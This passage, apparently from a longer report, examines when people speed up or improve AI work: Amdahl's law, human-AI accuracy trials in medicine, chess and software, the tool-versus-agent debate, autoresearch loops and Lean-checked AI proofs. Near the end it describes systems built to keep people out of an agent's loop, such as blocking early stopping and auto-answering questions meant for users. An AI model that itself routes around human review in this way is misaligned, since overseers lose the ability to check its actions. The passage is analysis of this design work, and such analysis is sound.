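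The survey also combines two kinds of delay that the worked example separates. A mathematician checking an AI's proof is doing the kind of reading that takes ten minutes in the example, while a biologist checking a predicted protein has to make it and test it in a living system, which is mostly experiment time. Nearly a quarter of the scientists said their constraint was physical experimentation or data collection, and in the physical sciences and engineering it was closer to a third. Taking people out of the loop wouldn't by itself remove that constraint. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist whom Hall interviewed, says even existing automated laboratories can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Computational fields can run the whole loop on computers, as Codreanu notes, though they still need good data and have to pay for computing power.

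Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Hale (2026) reports in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that AI is already speeding up the production of code and that review is the next bottleneck. A test suite can confirm that new code does what the tests cover, but it usually takes a reviewer who reads the change to judge whether the program should have that feature at all and whether anyone will be able to maintain it.

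### How real work departs from the law

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task in which the steps stay the same, each takes a set time, and the person checks every round before the next begins. Real work is more flexible, and most of the differences raise the limit on the speed of the whole task.

The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster machines often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The hydrologist could keep her 70-minute rounds and let the fast machine work for the full 60 minutes, doing what used to take 6,000. Counting her ten minutes of reading, each round would then contain 86 times as much work as before. The limit of 7 applies to how soon she can finish a given piece of work, not to how much the machine can do between readings. But 86 times as much work is rarely 86 times as useful. Trying 100 times as many forecasting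 methods will not make the forecast 100 times as accurate, and the result must still fit into the 2,400 words that she has time to read.

She could also read one result while the machine prepares the next, but this saves little time because in the fast version of the round she is already busy 94 percent of the time. Extra reviewers help more, because ten people can check ten proposals at once. Journals and arXiv handle volume this way. But extra reviewers don't help when each round depends on the previous decision, because only one proposal is ready to check at a time.

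The largest gains come from not checking everything. If she reads only one result in ten, her reading adds an average of one minute to each round, and the speedup rises from 6.6 to about 44. If she reads one in 100, the speedup is 100. Scientists may already work somewhat like this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that they followed up on the output, for instance to ask for a correction, after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. They may have checked some of the remaining output without writing back, so this figure doesn't measure how much they checked.

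Sampling is a good way to estimate how common errors are, but a poor way to catch them. A hydrologist who reads a random tenth of the changes will miss nine out of ten of those that would ruin the forecast. An automatic checker is a better filter when one is available. Reading all 120 rounds of the overnight run at ten minutes each would take her 20 hours, but she can skip nearly all of it because the program that computes the error has already discarded the changes that made the forecast worse.

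The human step can also get shorter or longer. A good chart of forecast errors might save the hydrologist most of her ten minutes, much as Ruth Day's table made prescriptions easier to read. But an unfamiliar method takes longer to judge than a familiar one, and an agent that has tried hundreds of methods is more likely to return with one she has never seen.

Where no automatic checker exists, another AI system might do the reading, but so far such systems are poor substitutes for experts in judging research ideas. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a test in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and whether they would want to pursue it. Automated evaluators, including the most advanced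 models, agreed only weakly with them. After the researchers trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, it did up to 27 percent better than the most advanced models and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers. That model still relies on the scientists' judgment, but they supplied it in advance, so rating the next idea doesn't require waiting for them.

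## Whether a person adds anything to a capable AI

Removing the hydrologist from the process makes each round much faster, but her forecasts may get worse. Her ten minutes of reading are worth the wait if she catches mistakes that the machine would have left in, but if she introduces more mistakes than she catches, she makes the forecasts both slower and less accurate.

### Three comparisons

Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, starts from the claim that people and AI systems perform better together than alone, and gives the standard example of a doctor who uses a model's predictions. Whether the claim is true depends on what the pair is compared with. A trial that compares people who have AI with people who don't measures whether the AI helps the person, while comparing the pair with the AI alone measures whether the person helps the AI. Comparing the pair with whichever of the two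 does better alone measures whether there is any reason to combine them.

A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge for legal reasons may only need to know whether the AI helps the doctor. The dispute between the tool view and the replacement view depends more on whether the doctor helps the AI. The same trial can have encouraging results on one of these questions and discouraging results on the other.

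### What a gain requires

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person reviews every answer and can override it. She corrects 30 percent of its errors, which is 3 of the 10, and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its right answers, which is 4.5 of the 90. The pair is right in 90 + 3 − 4.5 = 88.5 cases, so her review makes the results worse even though both of her rates seem good.

Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The share that the pair gets right, *P*, is:

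P = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

The pair beats the AI only if the errors she corrects outnumber the right answers she spoils, which means (1 − *a*)*c* > *as*, or equivalently *c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99 percent of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. In the example she is only six times as likely. The table shows the same reviewer working with four AIs.

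| AI alone, right per 100 | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Pair, right per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 3 | 69 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 78.75 |
| 90 | 3 | 4.5 | 88.5 |
| 99 | 0.3 | 4.95 | 94.35 |

The hypothetical reviewer makes the final answers more accurate if the AI alone is right less than about 86 percent of the time, and less accurate if it is right more often. A real reviewer would probably override the AI less as it improved, so she would spoil fewer correct answers. But she would also correct fewer errors, especially if the remaining ones were harder to spot.

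The formula doesn't include how well she would do alone. She can be worse than the AI on average and still help it, provided she can tell which of its answers are wrong. The formula also treats all errors as equal. If one of the three errors she corrects would have killed a patient, and the answers she spoils lead only to a repeated blood test, the hospital should keep her. A fuller version would weight each error by the harm it does and subtract the cost of her time.

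### Experiments published from 2020 to 2023

The largest collection of evidence on all three comparisons is now mostly of historical interest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and were found by searching 5,126 papers. The paper combines their 370 results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

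On the measures the experimenters used, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone (effect size g = 0.64). But the pair did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The results varied widely, largely depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Pairing them produced better results than either alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

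Vaccaro and colleagues describe one group of experimenters who used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. For every 100 reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though they did not test this.

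The kind of task mattered too. Pairs showed a loss when they chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Explaining the AI's answer, or showing how confident it was, made no significant difference.

In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their results were too uncertain to show whether this works better. The collection ends three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so it doesn't show how people fare with current models. But it is a reason to expect that people will help less often as AI overtakes them at more tasks.

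### Physicians with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late 2023 experiment in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final answer and the proposed next steps.

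The physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. But the researchers had refined the prompt for the solo runs, whereas many of the physicians had little experience with chatbots, and eight of the 50 had never used one.

Goh and colleagues warned against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients unsupervised. Human clinicians had already interviewed the patients, examined them and summarized what mattered, so in the "AI alone" condition the AI did only one step of the work loop. The same is true of most trials of this kind.

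The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test any of the explanations offered for its result. The physicians may have written poor prompts, fixed on their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 that they had customized for collaboration. Physicians scored 82 or 85 percent with it, depending on the workflow, against 75 percent with conventional resources. Better design helped the physicians considerably, but the AI alone still scored higher, at 90 percent.

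In a more recent trial, clinicians who used GPT-5 diagnosed complex cases more accurately than those without AI, but less accurately than GPT-5 alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France, who completed 556 evaluations and could list up to three diagnoses in each. Clinicians in the AI group first answered unaided, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their lists. Their final lists included the right diagnosis 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for clinicians without AI and 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone.

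In 178 evaluations, the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The clinicians switched to the right diagnosis in 85 and stayed wrong in 93. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the clinician saw a bad suggestion. These clinicians were too reluctant to change their minds, and their prompting can't explain the result because the researchers had prepared GPT-5's suggestions in advance.

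The benefit to the clinicians may be smaller outside the trial. The group without AI had no other reference sources, and all the participants were unpaid volunteers. The group with AI scored only 25.4 percent before seeing the suggestions, well below the group that never saw any. Some may have tried less hard on the first answer because they knew help was coming.

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
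|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird photographs (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| General medicine, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, customized GPT-4 (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. The bird task is the only one here in which people began with an advantage over the AI. It is also the only one in which the person and AI together did best.

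Many trials have no AI-only group, so they can measure only whether AI helps the person. The gains can be very large for beginners. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a study of 68 students, those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, against 32.4 percent for those without. One case was a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85 percent of the students with a model diagnosed correctly and none of the others did. In radiology, the gain was smaller. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that a model's standard advice raised physicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, though the format of the advice made a large difference.

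Gains on written cases may not carry over to patients. In 2025, 103 clinicians at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya treated 9,691 patients, using a language model built into the medical record for about half of them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment, failure was slightly less likely in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few failures in either group, even a very good assistant would have had little room to improve the outcome.

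AI doesn't always outperform clinicians, either. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues in which language models beat humans in only 33 percent of head-to-head comparisons. The models won less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Where the models didn't win, a clinician may well have something to add, as the people did with the birds.

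### Chess

Chess players used to beat machines, but now they can barely add to what machines do. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in the first match of "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. Neither player had to worry about missing a tactical trick, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

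In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with powerful computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers at once. They were good at directing the programs to the positions that needed deeper analysis. According to Garry Kasparov, teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers playing alone, and weak players who worked well with their computers beat strong players who worked poorly with theirs.

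The tournament showed that people could help the chess programs of 2005. It did not show that a person with a machine will always beat a machine, though people often cite it as proof of this. The programs of that time still misjudged some positions badly, so a person could find errors to correct. The amateurs also contributed a procedure for comparing programs and deciding where to search, but programmers can build at least part of such a procedure into the next program.

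The best chess programs now have ratings of around 3,600 on computer lists. The highest rating any person has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but no grandmaster would expect to win a match against one of these programs. If a program chose an adequate move in 999 positions out of 1,000, a person would have to be more than 999 times as likely to override a bad move as a good one to improve on its play. It's very hard to see how anyone could do that at normal playing speeds.

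People have a better chance of adding something to a chess program in correspondence chess. Players have days to consider each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use computers, so the time a person spends thinking is not a disadvantage. They can choose an opening that leads to complicated play, tell the program which lines to examine overnight, and choose between moves that it rates as equal. They can also look for fortresses, positions in which a program may report a winning advantage although the defender can hold out forever.

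It isn't clear how much this adds. In recent world championship finals, the players drew nearly all of their games. This may be because good programs on both sides leave people almost nothing to contribute, or because chess is a draw with good play, so even a real contribution would seldom produce a win. A tournament that also admitted programs playing without people, with the same computers and time per move, could help distinguish these explanations. If the programs also drew nearly all their games, the people would have added little that affects results.

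### Software developers

Some of the best-known evidence on whether AI helps people comes from trials of software developers. None of the results below compares developers using AI with AI alone, so they don't show whether the developers add anything.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the first of these trials in July 2025. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, believing AI had made them roughly a fifth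 faster.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

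The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, so the true speedup was probably greater. Lower pay may also have discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers would also work on something else while an agent was running, and then couldn't say how long the original task had taken them.

METR has since tried two other methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both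 were exaggerating.

The newest experiment avoids the problem of selective tasks by giving everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, working with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a better model makes the same kind of team more productive. However, the extra speed could come entirely from the model, with the people contributing no more than before, or even less.

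### What a fixed task leaves out

Someone who holds the tool view can accept all these results and reply that the trials cover too little of the work. Most give the person and the AI a ready-made problem with all the relevant facts, and then score one answer. In ordinary work, people also choose the problem, know things that nobody has written down, and can rearrange the work to suit a new tool. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) makes the last point in detail and calls for researchers to measure whole workflows, including the time people spend checking output, handling exceptions and repairing mistakes.

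Choosing the problem is the hardest of these to test, but METR's survey provides indirect evidence that it matters. If AI makes people three times as fast but their work at most twice as valuable, they may be using some of the time saved on less important tasks. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard because AI makes it quick, although the project hardly needs one. Choosing a good problem matters more when the work itself takes less time, but this doesn't show that people choose better than an AI would.

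Tests of AI alone on open-ended research are more direct. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new way to train models and compared their ideas with a method human researchers had recently found. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. In an earlier test by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already been optimizing for almost two years. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR gave only a hypothetical sketch of how people working with AI might do on this task, and newer models have come out since.

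Private knowledge could help a person a great deal. Suppose the hydrologist remembers that someone moved a river gauge upstream three years ago and never recorded it. She can then correct forecasts that look sensible to anyone else, without spoiling any good ones. In the formula, *c* goes up and *s* stays the same. METR's first group of developers had years of such knowledge about their projects, which may be one reason early AI tools slowed them down. But this advantage lasts only until someone writes the information down and gives it to the AI.

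Current models also fall short on many real jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8 percent of the projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index began. Clients write freelance briefs for outsiders, so the professionals' advantage probably doesn't come entirely from inside knowledge.

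People still do better than AI on most of those projects, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, human-AI pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI. This is the best support for the reply, but it is an inference, because neither test measured a person and an AI together. It also depends on people's lead over AI, which is shrinking quickly.

Evidence on redesigned workflows is thin. Wu and colleagues offer a framework and a worked example, in which an AI interviews people for a social survey while researchers decide what the survey is for and interpret the answers. They propose comparing it with a human interviewer and a fixed questionnaire but have no results yet. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that were free to reorganize however they liked. They used records of 300 million work events, such as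 code changes and meetings, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers produced code faster, but the firms' output of finished software rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

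## How AI systems work through a task without a person in the loop

Agents write code faster than people can review it, and one way to remove the delay is to let them continue without review. People argued about whether to build AI this way long before it was possible.

### From tools to agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for leaving decisions to a person. He criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which he called far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's account, both a tool and an agent first calculate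 which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action.

Programmers could separate these steps in nearly all the software Karnofsky knew, so he thought they could also separate them in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do every kind of intellectual work. He expected such a tool to be extremely useful, and much safer than an agent because it would have no reason to trick anyone. According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, he thought this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that a tool AI would not be simple to build, and that it was not obvious AGI should or would develop that way.

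The first chatbots fit Karnofsky's picture well, but AI companies soon began turning the same models into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they did so because users want agents and investors are excited about them.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first posted in 2016, Gwern predicted that AI tools would give way to agents that act without a person in the loop. The argument is partly economic. People want results more than advice, and someone who asks Google Maps for a route would prefer to arrive without driving. Agents can also be faster. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed. A firm may therefore prefer an agent even if it is worse in other respects. Gwern allowed that regulation and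 fear of rare disasters might slow the change.

The other part of the argument is that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose the hydrologist wants to find which of 1,000 sections of a river a pollutant enters. She can test the water at the boundary between two sections to learn whether the source is upstream. If she must choose all her sampling points in advance, she needs to sample all 999 boundaries to be sure of finding the right section. Choosing each point after seeing the last result lets her halve the remaining stretch each time, so she needs at most 10 samples.

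Gwern argues that AI systems benefit from making their own choices at every level. A program can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute. During training it can choose which examples to learn from, and during design it can choose its own settings. Once it can act in the world, it can choose the next experiment. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can refrain from acting wherever acting doesn't help.

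The proof doesn't show that the agent will be much better, and it assumes that the agent has learned when to do nothing. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a program, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense could make all of them while leaving every outside action to a person. The argument is stronger for choices that bring in new information. A tool could recommend each of the ten river samples, but it would have to wait each time for someone to collect it.

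### Services and forklifts

The engineer Eric Drexler accepted most of the automation but doubted that it required an agent of the kind Yudkowsky feared. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services develop and test others, so the collection can improve quickly. It could eventually do any task better than people without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

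Engineers have a financial reason to prefer narrow services. *LLMZero* (2026) compares two ways of adjusting a language model's training: a fixed workflow with fixed prompts, and an agent that decides for itself when to submit, check, stop or restart a training job. The agent had to keep the whole history of its work in its context, so the fees for the model running it were 73 times as high as the workflow's. It cost $635 to $1,146 per task, which limited it to 6 to 9 rounds of training, against 16 for the workflow.

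Drexler's picture of AI as a set of services responds to fears about agents more than it defends the tool view. One service can pass its output to the next without anyone reading it, and a chain of services can form a closed loop as easily as a single agent can.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied differently to Gwern in 2023. He granted that people would build agents and that humans need not always be in the loop, but he thought most of the intelligence would come from large models trained to predict static data. He called GPT an "intelligence forklift." He said that about 99.9 percent of the computing behind GPT-3.5 had gone into predicting the next word, and that a light "adapter" turned the result into a useful chatbot.

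That share has since fallen, because AI companies now spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Even if Barak was right about where the intelligence comes from, his argument suggests that agents are easier to build, because if a light adapter can turn the forklift into a chatbot, another may turn it into an agent. GPT-3 had only learned to predict text, yet Gwern was struck by how well it could already imitate an agent.

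### Learning without human examples

Barak's forklift depends on an enormous supply of human writing. The first version of AlphaGo, a program the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, also relied on human examples. It learned to imitate strong players from about 30 million positions in their games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In 2017 DeepMind showed that a program could learn Go without any human examples.

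Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules of Go and played random moves. Before each move, it searched ahead, using a neural network to judge which moves looked promising and who was likely to win. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had ranked highest and the final result. The improved network made later searches better, and training on their results improved the network further.

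After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it within a day. AlphaGo Zero chose moves, played them, and learned from the outcome millions of times without a person taking part in any step.

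People still chose the game and designed the network and the search. Go also suits a closed loop unusually well, because a computer can play as many games as its owner will pay for and the rules give an exact result every time. Hardly any other work has rules that settle the outcome, and a person who wants to close the loop has to supply a way to score it.

### Autoresearch, step by step

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent experiment with the training of a language model. It has three main files:

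| File | Who edits it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| program.md | A person | Instructions to the agent, in ordinary English |
| train.py | The agent | The model's design and the training procedure |
| prepare.py | Nobody during the run | Data preparation and the calculation of the score |

The agent starts by reading all three. It then forms a hypothesis, for instance that a different network shape or a higher learning rate would help, and edits train.py to test it. The program trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor. The time limit makes the experiments comparable, but a change that slows training has to help enough to make up for the lost speed.

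The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it didn't train on. A byte is roughly one English letter, and a lower score means the model predicts the text better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise, it restores the previous version. According to Karpathy's page *AutoResearch Explorer*, the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

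Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, during which it carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model and sped up its training by 11 percent. The agent was tuning a model much smaller than the one it ran on, so this was not an AI improving itself. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to do the same at scale. Many agents would test ideas on small models and try the best ones on larger models, with people contributing "(optionally)" at the edges.

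He says an agent can do this for any measure, as long as it is reasonably efficient to evaluate. The Decoder reports that he wants researchers to stop being the bottleneck where objective measures exist, but that he expects less of AI elsewhere: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that have tuned AI models automatically for years. He answered that a language model that can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments is far more powerful. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on autoresearch. They gave nine methods the same 24 hours of training time and ran each three times. Some methods could change only 14 numbers and options in the training program, within ranges the researchers had set, while others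 could rewrite the program.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Agent with a mid-sized open model | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with the same model | Whole program | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole program | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
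| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE is an algorithm from 2011 that estimates which settings tend to score well and tries more like them. It did about as well as an agent with Claude Opus 4.6, with a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The best result came from a hybrid in which a classical method kept track of the search and the language model chose the settings in about 30 percent of trials. Stronger models have come out since and may do better alone.

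A closed loop needs only something to propose changes and an automatic checker to score them, so it can work without a language model or much intelligence. A language model has the advantage of being able to change things that nobody put on a list, though on this task the researchers' list of 14 settings was good enough.

An agent has more room to use this advantage on a larger task. *Athanor* (2026) describes an agent 12 hours into an attempt to improve a language model. The agent had set up a small program to wake it when a result appeared in the training log. When the result came, it compared the model's test answers from before training with those after 25 steps, and found that the model tended to get stuck repeating itself when it always picked the most likely next word. Five of the six test tasks ran the model that way, so the agent wrote new training code in which a quarter of the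 practice answers used the same method. It also removed the larger logic puzzles from the training problems, ordered a new dataset and stopped the existing run, which had been going for 2 hours and 40 minutes. The agent made all of these choices in a single turn, and they are the kind Gwern had in mind, about data, computation and experiments.

An agent may stop to ask a question, so engineers have to take steps to keep people out of the loop. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes a system in which an agent speeds up the training of language models. If the agent tries to finish early, a program blocks it until it has spent its budget or recorded evidence for stopping. If it tries to ask the user something, another program sends an instruction to take the default option and log what it assumed. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can improve language models, includes the rule "There will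 be no user interaction."

### Proof checkers

Mathematics has an even better automatic checker than autoresearch does. Lean, the most popular proof checker, checks theorems and proofs written in a formal language. An AI system can try any argument, and Lean will reject the invalid ones. The system must not change the statement of the theorem, just as it must not change prepare.py in autoresearch.

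In October 2026 OpenAI's models used this structure on the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture holds, roughly, that waves can stay very strongly focused only for a short time, so at a typical moment the focusing is far weaker than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026, in Chinese), OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on October 18 and had a version verified in Lean the next day. The proof also settled two other famous problems, the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures, which mathematicians already knew would follow from the local smoothing conjecture.

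OpenAI published the proof on October 26, a week after Lean accepted it. It spent part of that week asking outside experts how to release the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and the experts as shepherds who would organize groups to understand them. The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain logic puzzles are for computers. Two of the three experts who agreed to lead the work on that result, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped propose the hypothesis. A third result, in physics, had no Lean version, so physicists had to read it themselves.

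On November 6, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced another proof, this time of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed nearly two decades earlier. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could ever answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. After *T* looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2*T*. They conjectured that if such a polynomial varies much, at least one bit must change its value noticeably, on average, when flipped. If so, an ordinary computer can read that bit, find the next most influential one, and continue. After a moderate number of looks, the remaining bits hardly matter, and it can predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings.

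PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, which ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of the run. Lean accepted the proof. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice.

People had chosen both problems and decided they were important. Sogge's conjecture was worth proving because others had spent decades working out what would follow from it. Aaronson and Ambainis explained at the outset why theirs mattered, and some researchers organized their careers around it. People also judged the results. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August read PSI's proof and called it "a huge result". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted he hadn't yet understood the proof but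 believed it, partly because Lean had accepted it and partly because human experts had gone through it.

OpenAI had already run the same process in bulk. On October 6 it released 372 results, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost every one. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, so the model succeeded on roughly one in 11. They very roughly estimate the average cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

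Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If a mistake in a definition means that no object fits it, any theorem about "every" such object is true, just as any claim about every number that is both even and odd is true. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems. A person has to make that comparison, but it is fairly quick because they can read the statement and its definitions and skip the proof, which may be hundreds of times as long.

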